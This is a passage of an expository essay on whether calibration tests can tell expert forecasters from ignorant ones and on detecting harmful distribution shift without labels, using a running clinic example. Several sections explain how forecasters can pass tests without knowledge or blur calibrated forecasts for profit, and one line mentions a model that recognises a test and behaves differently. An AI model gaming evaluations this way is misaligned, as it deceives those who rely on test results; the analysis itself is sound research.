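Player 2 can keep the error from settling at zero by using Dawid's trick for long enough on each turn. Suppose Player 1 starts with a million days on which the forecaster is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Player 2 then adds days whose weather contradicts the forecast, each with an error of at least 50 points. After at most another million days, the average error in one of the groups is at least 25 points. Player 1 can lower it again by adding many more well-forecast days, but Player 2 will then use the trick again and bring the error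 in one of the groups back to at least 25 points.

Dawid had already replied to Schervish that sequences on which no computable forecaster is calibrated are rare in the sense that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of them probability zero. Belot doesn't dispute this, but he shows that the set contains topologically typical sequences.

Neither notion of "rare" gives the probability of failure at a real clinic. A probability of zero depends on the prior used to calculate it, and we don't know whether that prior suits the clinic. The topological notion can class an outcome as rare even when its probability is 1. Player 2 could also keep the share of rainy days from settling down, by adding rain until the share is above 75% and, on the next turn, dry days until it is below 25%. Sequences with a stable share of rain are therefore meagre too, yet a fair coin produces one with probability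 1. Belot's result does show that no record of good forecasts, however long, rules out later failure. He thinks this need not worry a practical statistician. He is arguing against the view that rationality *requires* the certainty that Dawid described.

### How to pass without knowing anything

The opponent in Dawid's construction has to see the forecast before choosing the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence without knowing anything about the weather. This holds even if the opponent knows everything about the method except the result of the random draw.

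The forecaster keeps a count of rainy days for each possible forecast, here multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained on 11 of the 20 days with a forecast of 40%, 3 more than the 8 expected, and on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 50%, 1 fewer than the 10 expected. The forecaster now chooses between these two forecasts at random, picking 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. In general, the chance of picking each forecast is proportional to the size of the other one's error.

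The sum of the squared errors is 3² + 1² = 10. The table shows its average value after one more day.

| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 13.96 | 7.76 |
| Always 50% | 9.25 | 11.25 |
| Random choice | 10.43 | 10.38 |

Against a fixed forecast, the opponent can pick the weather that increases the error more. If the forecaster instead chooses randomly between two suitable neighbouring forecasts, both kinds of weather have almost the same small effect. If some forecast has no error, the forecaster can use that one. Otherwise, a suitable pair always exists, because the errors must change sign somewhere between 0%, which can only have had too much rain, and 100%, which can only have had too little. The total error therefore grows much more slowly than the number of days, apart from a small remainder that comes from rounding to multiples of 10%.

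*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that the remaining error is unavoidable. If the possible forecasts are at least a fixed step apart, an opponent can repeatedly force an average error of a quarter of that step, or 2.5 points here. With steps of 1%, this lower limit falls to 0.25 points. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that, beyond a chosen tolerance, the error of such strategies shrinks like 1/√T over T days, and proves that no faster rate is possible in general. A forecaster with no knowledge therefore doesn't need an unusually long test to look good.

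Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them without randomness. For example, a forecaster can match the average forecast to the overall share of rain by forecasting 100% whenever there has been more rain than forecast so far and 0% whenever there has been less. Vovk and colleagues show that the total error then never exceeds one day, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the share of rain. They also treat a test as the strategy of a sceptic who bets against the forecasts and refutes them by growing rich. If the sceptic's bet changes continuously with the forecast, a forecaster who knows the strategy can choose a forecast at which the sceptic bets nothing. If there is no such forecast, the forecaster can choose 0% or 100%, whichever leaves the sceptic unable to win.

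Forecasts made in this way can still be sensible. Vovk and colleagues tested one such method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts on the random bits were almost indistinguishable from those of the forecaster with the uniform prior, and they fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. The method learned from the outcomes as they came in, with no prior information about the process.

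### Which other tests have the same weakness?

Calibration tests are among those that statisticians call prequential, which use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, defend this restriction as a principle of good assessment, arguing that what a forecaster *would* have said in other circumstances should not count.

Prequential tests use only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, which limits what passing one can prove. Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that ignorant forecasters can also pass tests that compare forecasts with frequencies on many chosen subsequences of days. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a general result: if a prequential test rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true process, someone who knows nothing about the process can pass it with high probability on every sequence by randomizing their forecasts.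 Eran Shmaya and, separately, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result in 2008.

The reason comes from game theory. If an ignorant forecaster knew how the opponent would choose the weather, they could announce that process and pass. Under certain conditions, the minimax theorem implies that they can do almost as well without this knowledge by randomizing.

For example, suppose someone will draw a number from 1 to 100, and an expert announces a probability for each number beforehand. The tester counts up from the least probable number, stopping before the total probability exceeds 5%, and rejects the expert if the number drawn is among those counted. An expert who announces the true probabilities is rejected at most 5% of the time. An ignorant expert can pick five numbers at random, give each a probability of 0.99%, and divide the remaining probability equally among the other 95.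 The tester then rejects only if one of those five is drawn. Whatever number is drawn, there is a 5% chance that the expert picked it, so the ignorant expert passes 95% of the time.

Seeing the expert's entire theory, not just one forecast, doesn't help the tester in this example. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, prove that it doesn't help in any test where passing depends on finitely many outcomes. Real audits are in this group because they have a fixed last day. Choosing a prequential test at random doesn't help either, because a forecaster who knows the probability of each test being chosen can still make failure unlikely, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. But no strategy passes all prequential tests at once, and Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a prequential test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate.

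### A test that an ignorant forecaster can fail

The theorem does not apply to Olszewski and Sandroni's own test, because that test never gives a final pass. The test also requires the forecaster's whole theory, including the probability of rain after every history that could have happened but didn't.

In a simplified version, the tester lists infinitely many weather sequences, such as all those that stay dry forever after some day. The list has to include a continuation of every possible finite record. The tester gives each listed sequence a danger zone, which contains all sequences that match it up to some day. The first zone must have a probability of at most 1/64 under the expert's theory, the second at most 1/128, and so on. The tester rejects the theory if the actual weather enters any of these zones, unless the weather follows one of the listed sequences forever.

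If the expert claims that rain is a daily coin flip and the first sequence on the list is "always dry", the first danger zone consists of all sequences that start with six dry days. The second consists of all sequences that match the second sequence on the list for the first seven days. If the theory is true, the total chance of rejection is at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, or about 3%. Picking a theory at random can't protect an ignorant expert on every sequence, because a long enough run of dry days, perhaps a very long one, puts the weather in the danger zone of nearly all the theories they might have picked.

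Olszewski and Sandroni guarantee only that such sequences exist. They don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. If the tester is considering a finite number of processes that might govern the weather, an ignorant expert can be almost sure of passing under all of them. The test is also odd because rejection depends on an arbitrary list. It shows that a test can be immune to manipulation in principle, but it would be hard to recommend for practical use, such as in a hospital.

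Requiring a whole theory is less of an obstacle with a trained model than with a human expert, because a tester who has a copy of the model can run it on any history, including ones that never occurred. The test still never gives a final pass, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether to buy the model.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

Testing two forecasters together can reveal what testing one alone misses. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test called cross-calibration, which *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes. The tester groups days by the combination of all the experts' forecasts, rather than by one expert's forecast, and checks each expert's calibration within each group.

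In the example where each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, an informed expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, while an ignorant expert always forecasts 50%. Both pass an ordinary calibration test. The ignorant expert fails a test that groups days by both experts' forecasts, because it rains on 80% of the days when the informed expert says 80% and the ignorant one says 50%. Feinberg and Stewart proved that an informed expert always passes this second test in the long run, and that an ignorant expert tested alongside an informed one can pass only for a topologically small set of processes. However, if both experts in the weather example always forecast 50%, both pass the second test too.

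Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test compares two forecasters by the probability each gave to the actual sequence of outcomes. If these probabilities are f and g, the first forecaster's score is f/(f + g). Suppose rain is a fair coin flip, and one expert always says 60% while the other always says 10%. After five rainy and five dry days, the first expert scores 99.3%. Both experts' forecasts are wrong, so a high score doesn't show that a forecaster is right.

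Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreement between models to improve their forecasts, assuming that the cases come from a fixed distribution. Suppose one model's risk estimates for a large group of patients are all at least 20 points higher than another's. At least one model's average must then be off by 10 points or more, and a moderate number of diagnoses is enough to identify a model that is wrong. The tester corrects that model for the group, which reduces its squared error, and repeats the comparison until the models almost agree on almost everyone. This works however complex the models are, but they may still be far from the truth when they agree. Two hospital models trained on the same records might agree from the start, in which case the procedure would never correct them at the screening clinic.

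### Contracts that only informed experts accept

Economists have asked whether a buyer can screen out ignorant experts, when tests can't, by offering a contract that only informed experts will accept. Payments under the contract depend on the forecast and the outcome. This fails if expertise means already knowing the right probabilities and there are finitely many possible outcomes, because any contract that every informed expert would accept is also acceptable to ignorant experts, whatever they believe. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) restates this result from earlier work by Olszewski and Sandroni, then shows that defining expertise as the ability to find things out avoids it.

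Their contract pays the expert a fee. The expert names the outcome they think least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. Say that a treatment will either work or fail, and that one of these outcomes has a probability of 75%, but nobody knows which. Someone with no further information, who considers the two cases equally likely, will pay the penalty half of the time. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the more probable outcome 75% of the time. By naming the other outcome, the expert pays the penalty with a probability of

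0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

With a fee of 45, a penalty of 100 and a pilot study that costs 5, the expert gains 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 on average. The ignorant person loses 5 on average and should refuse. But an ignorant person who is convinced the treatment will probably work expects to pay the penalty only 25% of the time, and so accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to ignorant people with certain beliefs. The buyer also needs to know roughly how much an expert can learn and at what cost.

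A clinic could offer the company that sells a diagnostic model a fee with a penalty for poor performance on the clinic's own patients, and the company would accept or refuse. A seller who can run a pilot study at the clinic has an advantage over one who can't, but an overconfident seller will also sign.

### Models that aren't trying to pass, and models that are

Most strategies for passing a calibration test without knowledge require seeing the outcome of each forecast before making the next. A model can't use them if its parameters stay fixed after training and it receives no diagnoses. If the hospital model's forecasts were calibrated across thousands of the clinic's patients, these strategies would be a poor explanation, and the result would be real evidence about the patients tested. Extending it to later patients would require assuming that they are similar, because a fixed model can't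 correct itself when the environment changes.

A fixed model can also be calibrated with very little knowledge, like the one that gave every patient a 1% chance. *Experts Don't Cheat* notes that anyone can give nearly calibrated probabilities for a fixed collection of logical statements by reporting the share that are true, perhaps separately for a few types of statement. The paper conjectures that some reasoning errors of language models are a more complex version of this. If so, ordinary training can produce a model that is calibrated but has little knowledge, without anyone intending it.

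In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. This score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes still vary among days with the same forecast. If rainy and dry days alternate, forecasting 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days gives a Brier score of 0, while forecasting 50% every day gives 0.25. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the difference is entirely in refinement.

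Foster and Hart also make use of the fact that a forecaster can pass without knowledge. They show that one can calibrate any forecaster as outcomes arrive, without losing the forecaster's expertise. One simple method is to replace each forecast with how often the outcome occurred when the forecaster made the same forecast before. At the clinic, this method changes "50%" to 8.3%, a correction that Dawid's Bayesian can't make without inconsistency. The method requires a steady supply of diagnoses.

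Selection for passing changes what a good result means. If a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error, a version that gives everyone the base rate may well win. Models that go on learning from outcomes in use could, in principle, also learn something like Foster and Vohra's strategy if their training rewarded calibration alone. (A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it is a separate problem.)

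Knowledge doesn't remove the problem if the forecaster has other interests. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who knows the true probabilities, has to pass a calibration test, and profits from the user's decisions. The expert can't exaggerate but can blur. With the persistent weather, the truthful forecasts are 80% and 20%. An expert who says 60% instead of 80% two-thirds of the time, and 40% otherwise, and does the reverse on days with a true probability of 20%, is still calibrated, because

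2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%

Jain and Perchet prove that a calibration test allows any blurring of the forecasts that preserves averages in this way, and no other change. An expert who pushes the forecasts to 100% and 0% fails the test.

A company that earns money from follow-up tests could exploit this at the screening clinic, which orders a test whenever the chance of illness is above 5%. An honest company would sell a model that gives the 108 of every 1,000 patients with the sign a probability of 8.3% and the rest 0.1%, so the clinic would order 108 tests. The company could instead sell a model that adds 73 randomly chosen patients without the sign to the first group and gives all 181 the group's true average of 5.02%. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but the clinic would order 73 more tests, all of them needless.

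The blurring worsens the Brier score only slightly, from 0.0092 to 0.0095. A clinic that had only the company's model would have no reason to think 0.0095 was too high.

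## Detecting changed inputs and telling harmful change from harmless

A clinic that has no diagnoses yet can't measure a model's calibration on its own patients, and a model that is well calibrated at the hospital may not be at the clinic. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained image classifiers by several methods and tested them on increasingly blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whatever the method, and good calibration on undistorted held-out pictures often didn't carry over to distorted ones. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to fit held-out data, worked well on undistorted pictures, but on strongly distorted ones it did much worse than averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.

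Recent models can still lose accuracy when their inputs change. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN on 14 datasets, each divided into a familiar population and a different one. In one dataset, TabPFN had labelled examples of forest between 2,000 and 2,500 metres, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9% when it had to classify forest above 3,000 metres. In another, it had census records of men, and its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4% when it had to predict the incomes of women.

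Drift-Resilient TabPFN has gradual change built into its prior, but on the new populations it was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. On the datasets where the ordinary network had lost the most accuracy, it was 2.2 points less accurate. (These averages count one dataset twice, with its images encoded in two ways.) It was 3.8 points more accurate on the forest data but 8.0 points less accurate on a dataset that moves from photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches. Few of these changes resemble the gradual drift that its designers simulated, so the results provide little evidence of how it handles gradual drift.

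Even without diagnoses, a clinic can at least check whether its inputs have changed.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test takes two sets of inputs, without labels, and measures whether they differ by more than chance would explain. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within each set with their similarity across the two sets. For n old inputs x and m new inputs y,

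MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, y_j)

Here k measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ is the median distance between pairs. In the simplest case, each input is just "sign" or "no sign", and k is 1 if two patients match and 0 if they don't. Two hospital patients match with probability 0.705, two screening-clinic patients with probability 0.807, and one patient from each place with probability 0.751. In large samples, therefore,

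MMD² = 0.705 + 0.807 − 2 × 0.751 = 0.010

MMD² would be zero if the sign were equally common in both places, but in small samples, chance alone makes it positive. To set the false-alarm rate, the tester pools the two sets, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If the test raises an alarm only when the original value exceeds 95% of these shuffled values, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

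A tester can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new and test it on inputs it wasn't trained on. Suppose there are 100 test inputs, each equally likely to be old or new. A classifier that guesses at random gets at least 59 right 4.4% of the time, so 59 is a suitable threshold for an alarm. If the sign is the only input, the best possible classifier labels patients with the sign "hospital" and the rest "clinic". It is right 53.6% of the time and reaches the threshold in about 16% of tests.

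Images and long records contain thousands of numbers, and a test's power (its probability of detecting a real change) falls as more of those numbers are irrelevant. Suppose one measurement shifts by 0.3 standard deviations in a batch of 100 patients, and the tester compares the batch with a very large set of old records. A test of that measurement alone detects the change 85% of the time. A test that adds up the squared differences in 100 independent measurements, only one of which has changed, detects it 16% of the time. With 1,000 measurements, the detection rate is 7.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

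Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of reducing the number of dimensions before testing in *Failing Loudly* (2019). Using the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task worked best overall. For each label, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the probability the model gives that label. With ten labels, each test uses a threshold of 0.5%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This method can't detect input changes that don't affect the model's outputs.

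None of these tests can show that nothing has changed. Suppose the hospital has enough records for the clinic to treat 18% as the exact share of hospital patients with the sign, and the clinic tests 100 of its own patients. The MMD test raises an alarm if the number with the sign differs from the expected 18 by at least 8, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has changed. At the screening clinic, where the true share is 10.8%, the test raises an alarm only 48% of the time, even though illness is ten times rarer there than at the hospital. With 500 patients, it would detect the change more than 99% of the time.

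A confidence interval is more informative than a passed test. If 12 of the 100 patients have the sign, the test passes, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 6.4% to 20%. If only the prevalence has changed, that interval is compatible with any prevalence from zero to 12.5%.

### Why harmless changes raise alarms

Two-sample tests flag any sufficiently large difference in the inputs, including differences that don't hurt the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues classed 7 of their 14 changes as harmless. On these, an MMD test raised an alarm on an average of 83% of batches, and a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones did so on 91%, although both had a false-alarm rate of 5% on unchanged inputs. The alarms were correct because the inputs had changed, but a user couldn't tell from them whether to stop relying on the model.

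Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy that a change costs:

accuracy lost = E[ (r − 1) · wrong ]

The average is over the old population. "Wrong" is 1 for cases that the model gets wrong and 0 for the others, and r is how many times as common a case is in the new population as in the old. Only the frequency of the model's mistakes matters. A test on inputs alone can't distinguish the cases that the model gets wrong from those it gets right, so it reacts just as strongly to changes among the latter.

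To apply the formula to the hospital's model, suppose users treat everyone with the sign as ill and everyone else as healthy. Among 1,000 hospital patients, they misclassify 90 healthy patients with the sign and 10 ill patients without it. At the screening clinic, the counts are 99 and 1, so r is 1.1 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The loss is 0.09 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0, and accuracy stays at 90%. When family doctors refer patients because of the shadow, the counts are 300 and about 5, and accuracy falls to 69.5%.

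Calibration, by contrast, fails at the screening clinic and holds for the referred patients. The methods in the rest of this section define harm as lost accuracy, so even a perfect detector would raise an alarm for the referred patients but miss the calibration failure at the screening clinic.

### Whether another model could disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces Detectron, which tests whether the training data determine the answers for new cases. Detectron trains additional classifiers to agree with the original model on the training data and disagree with it as much as possible on a new batch. It then compares the disagreement rate with the rate on batches from the old population.

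Suppose the hospital treats only adults. A second model could make the same diagnoses as the first for all adults and the opposite ones for all children. If the new batch comes from another hospital for adults, the second model's diagnoses can hardly differ from the first's without also differing on the training data. If it comes from a children's hospital, they can differ for every patient. The old records don't determine what the sign means in children, so they don't support the original model's diagnoses there.

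An unsupported diagnosis can still be right. If the illness looks the same in children, the model works well at the children's hospital, and the alarm is false. The model can also make errors that comparing it with a second model can't reveal. Every patient at the screening clinic either has the sign or doesn't, and the hospital has plenty of records of both kinds, so a second model that agrees with the first on those records must also agree with it at the clinic, even when both are wrong.

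Detectron needs the training data and new training runs for every batch, which is a problem if the data are confidential or the model is large. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, proposed a method in 2025 that needs neither. D3M gives a network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a whole distribution of possible outputs for each case. The method has three stages:

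1. Train the network on labelled data from the old population. Its average prediction is the prediction that users see.
2. Take a batch of old cases held back from training. Draw many alternative sets of labels from the network's distribution, record how often each set differs from the average prediction, and keep the highest rate. Repeat for many batches.
3. Do the same with a new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is in the top 5% of the recorded ones.

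If the hospital's model had no uncertainty about its probabilities, these alternative labels would be random draws from them. A draw would differ from the model's prediction half the time for a patient with the sign and 1.2% of the time for a patient without it. The average disagreement would be 10% at the hospital, 30.5% among referred patients and 6.5% at the screening clinic. These are the model's own estimates of its error rate. They are right for the hospital and the referred patients but too low for the screening clinic, where the true rate is 10%.

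The paper proves that an idealized version of D3M detects harmful changes and resists false alarms from harmless ones, under certain assumptions about the change. That version searches all models that do well on the old population for the one whose predictions differ most from the original model's. This search is impossible in practice, so D3M uses randomly drawn models instead, which the proof doesn't cover. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues found that some of these models don't do well on the old population, though the theory requires them to. They report good results on images, heart-disease records and hospital mortality.

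### Reversing the burden of proof

A user who wants approval to rely on a model, rather than a warning, can start by assuming that the model is not good enough. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) does this with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy on the user's data is more than a margin m below its accuracy on the provider's test data. The filter outputs "suitable" if the test rejects this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a batch that is too small leads to "inconclusive" instead of a pass.

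The user has no labels, so the filter has to estimate accuracy. For each case, it computes several signals from the model's output, such as the highest probability and how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. A logistic regression, fitted on separate labelled data from the provider, uses these signals to estimate the probability that the model's prediction is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over the test data and over the user's data, and compares the two averages.

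Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on satellite images, online comments and pictures of cells. They report that the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3% on the satellite images. But the comparison is reliable only if the estimated probabilities of being correct are calibrated for the user's data, which they say is impossible without assumptions. If the user's population is a subgroup of the provider's, multicalibration can help. Otherwise, they recommend continued checks and an adjusted margin.

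For example, at the hospital with the harmless infection, the share of patients with the sign rises from 18% to 36%. The filter has learned that predictions are right for 50% of patients with the sign and 98.8% of the others, so it estimates that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 81.2%. The true accuracy is 72%, because only a quarter of patients with the sign are now ill. With a margin of 10 points and enough patients, the filter would classify the model as suitable even though its accuracy had fallen by 18 points.

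### Making a prior-fitted network contradict itself

Methods that retrain a model to disagree with itself don't transfer easily to prior-fitted networks, which keep the same parameters for every task. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues therefore change only the decoder, the small last part of the network that turns its internal representation of a case into probabilities. Their method, CALD, works as follows:

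1. Give the network 1,024 labelled cases from the old population as its table of examples. Set aside 128 more labelled cases as "anchors".
2. Take a batch of 128 other old cases, ignore their labels, and record the network's prediction ŷ for each.
3. Adjust the decoder in 50 small steps so that it contradicts these predictions but stays right on the anchors. Record the final loss on the anchors, λ, and restore the original decoder.
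4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other batches, 50 in total.
5. Do the same with a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if its λ is among the lowest 5% of the recorded values.

The adjustment in step 3 reduces the sum of two losses. With C possible labels and q for the network's probability, these are

anchor loss = average of −log q(y | x) over the anchors

disagreement loss = average of −(1/(C − 1)) Σ log q(c | x) over the batch, summing over all labels c except ŷ

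A *low* loss on the anchors is the warning because, if the network represents the new cases very differently from the anchors, a decoder can contradict the network's predictions on those cases without affecting the anchors. When the batch resembles the anchors, such a decoder will tend to get the anchors wrong too, so the anchor loss stays high.

For one step of size η, the change in the anchor loss is approximately

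−η ( ‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ )

where g_a and g_e are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If ‖g_a‖² is 1 and the inner product is −0.6, the anchor loss falls only 40% as fast as it would without interference. On very unfamiliar inputs, the inner product should be near zero. In a check on five datasets, detection fell to exactly the level of chance when Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement loss, so the signal does depend on it.

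The false-alarm bound is a ranking argument. If the new batch comes from the old population, its λ and the K recorded values are exchangeable, so the new value is equally likely to take any rank among them. The probability of an alarm at level α is then at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

which is 7.0% for α = 5% and K = 50. In tests on unchanged data from six datasets, the average false-alarm rate was between 6.4% and 6.8%, depending on the conditions. The bound requires fixing the anchors, the table of examples and all settings in advance. It covers a single batch, so a clinic that tests every week needs further protection. It also says nothing about harmless changes, because inputs that have changed are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

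A second theorem concerns detection. It says that λ is lower on average for new inputs than for old ones if

ε < γ/B

where γ is the strength of the interference on old inputs, ε measures how much the representations of new cases still overlap with those of the anchors, and B is a constant. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and the condition held on none of them. The theorem therefore applies only to changes more extreme than any of those ten.

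They also measured the interference directly and found it weaker on the new inputs in nine of the ten benchmarks. The effect was weakest or reversed in the two benchmarks where λ hardly differed between old and new inputs. This supports their explanation of how CALD works, but it doesn't guarantee that CALD will detect the next change.

### How CALD compares with simpler methods

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other methods on all 14 datasets, using two networks, TabPFN and TabICL. A good method raises an alarm on the seven harmful changes but not on the seven harmless ones. The table shows average results for CALD and five of the others. The last column leaves out the census dataset with men and women.

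| Method | Alarms, harmful changes | Silence, harmless changes | Silence without the census dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% | 20% |
| Classifier of old against new | 89% | 9% | 10% |
| Tests on the model's outputs | 88% | 47% | 55% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 45% | 52% |
| GradOrth (distance from familiar representations) | 76% | 64% | 61% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 38% |
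| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 50% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best balance, though not a complete solution. With TabICL, CALD has the best combined result in the first two columns, but its advantage over average confidence is small and depends on the census dataset. Average confidence also requires no change to the decoder.

CALD raised no alarms on that dataset because λ moved in the wrong direction, not because CALD recognized the change as harmless. λ separated the women's records from the men's completely, but it was higher for the women, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and CALD raises an alarm only when λ is low. The paper lists four harmless changes on which the better version of CALD raised no alarm at least 92% of the time, and the signal was reversed in three of them.

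The comparison also favours CALD because the researchers chose the step size η for each dataset and network after looking at results on the shifted data, which a real user couldn't do. With a single step size of 0.001, CALD's average ability to separate old batches from new ones hardly changed, but individual results did. For TabICL on a set of everyday photographs, the probability that CALD ranked a new batch as more suspicious than an old one fell from 99.6% to 76.9%. For TabPFN on one set of tissue images, it rose from 67.5% to 99.9%.

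The division of changes into harmful and harmless is itself questionable. Nguyen and colleagues called a change harmful if accuracy fell by more than √(ln(20)/1280), or 4.8 points, a cautious limit on what chance could produce with 1,280 cases. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8% (4.5 points before rounding). The error rate nearly doubled, yet the change counts as harmless, and a detector is credited for not flagging it. Both this fall and the 4.4-point fall on a dataset of bank customers would be highly significant in a standard comparison of two proportions. Treating a fall smaller than the threshold as evidence of no harm repeats the mistake of treating a passed two-sample test as evidence of no change.

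CALD also raised alarms where accuracy improved. On hospital readmissions, TabPFN had examples of emergency patients and was 2.3 points *more* accurate on planned admissions. The anchor loss nevertheless ended at about 0.4 for the planned admissions and 0.75 for the emergency patients, a clearer separation than on some harmful changes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such alarms to changes among cases that the network gets right, and they exclude pure label shift and concept shift from CALD's scope. (Concept shift may leave the inputs exactly as they were.)

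They suggest adding a second signal, the fall in the network's average confidence from the anchors to the new batch, and raising an alarm only when both signals trigger. This can only remove alarms, so it can't increase the false-alarm rate. But the fall in confidence matches the fall in accuracy only if the network's confidence is about right on very unfamiliar cases, and they acknowledge that nobody can check this without labels from the new population.

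## What unlabelled deployment data cannot settle

Better detectors would not remove the need for labels. Suppose a clinic that buys the hospital's model has scanned so many patients that sampling error is negligible. It knows that 18% of the hospital's patients show the sign and that 10.8% of its own do, but it has no diagnoses. At least three environments fit these figures.

In the first, as at the screening clinic, only 1% of patients are ill and the sign is as reliable as at the hospital:

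0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108

In the second, family doctors send fewer patients with the shadow to this clinic, but half of those who arrive with it are ill, as at the hospital. In the third, a harmless condition that leaves the same shadow has become less common. Prevalence is still 10%, but only 2% of healthy patients now show the sign:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.108

The last column shows how often users are wrong if they treat everyone with the sign as ill and everyone else as healthy.

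| Per 1,000 patients | Ill | Ill, among the 108 with the sign | Ill, among the 892 without | Risk after a positive sign | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence fell | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8.3% | 10% |
| Outcomes given the sign unchanged | 65 | 54 | 11 | 50% | 6.5% |
| False positives fell | 100 | 90 | 10 | 83.3% | 2.8% |

The model estimates a 50% chance of illness for patients with the sign in all three environments. The estimate is six times too high in the first, correct in the second and far too low in the third.

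The clinic cannot determine from its scans, however many it collects, which of the three environments it is in. If patients arrive independently, the probability of any particular series of scans depends only on the 10.8%, so it is the same in all three. A procedure that uses these scans, the hospital's records and the model's parameters will therefore give any particular answer with the same probability in all three. Any risk it reports after a positive sign will be off by at least 37.5 percentage points in either the first environment or the third. More detailed scans would divide the patients into finer groups, but the clinic wouldn't know the risk in those groups either.

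### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose a tester knows the old environment perfectly, including its labels, and knows how often each input occurs in the new one. The tester can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new environment only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible value for the probability of each label given each input. Those probabilities would also be enough to construct the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. So no estimator works for every kind of shift. An estimator that is always right under covariate shift will be wrong under a label shift that produces the same observable data.

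An older bound separates what a tester can measure from what they can't. In the form that Tian (2024) gives in *Lecture 2*, and leaving out sampling error, it is

new error ≤ old error + distance between the inputs + average change in the chance of the outcome given the input

For the clinic, the first two terms are 10% and 7.2 points. The third is 8.4 points in the first environment and zero in the second, and the clinic needs diagnoses to find out which value applies.

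Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that a cleverer learning algorithm cannot always do without such terms. Any algorithm that receives labelled cases from the old environment and unlabelled ones from the new can fail, even if the chance of each outcome given the input never changes and the two sets of inputs are arbitrarily close on their measure of distance. In their example, inputs are points spaced at tiny equal intervals on a line. The old data contain every second point, always labelled 0, and the new data contain the points in between, always labelled 1. One fixed rule labels all the points, so this is covariate shift. A method that compares how many points fall in each stretch of the line would find almost no difference between the two sets, but a classifier that learned to predict 0 from the old data is wrong on nearly all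 the new points.

Real labels rarely alternate like this, but we can rule it out only by assuming something about how smooth or simple the true rule is. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of cases required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the environments are related.

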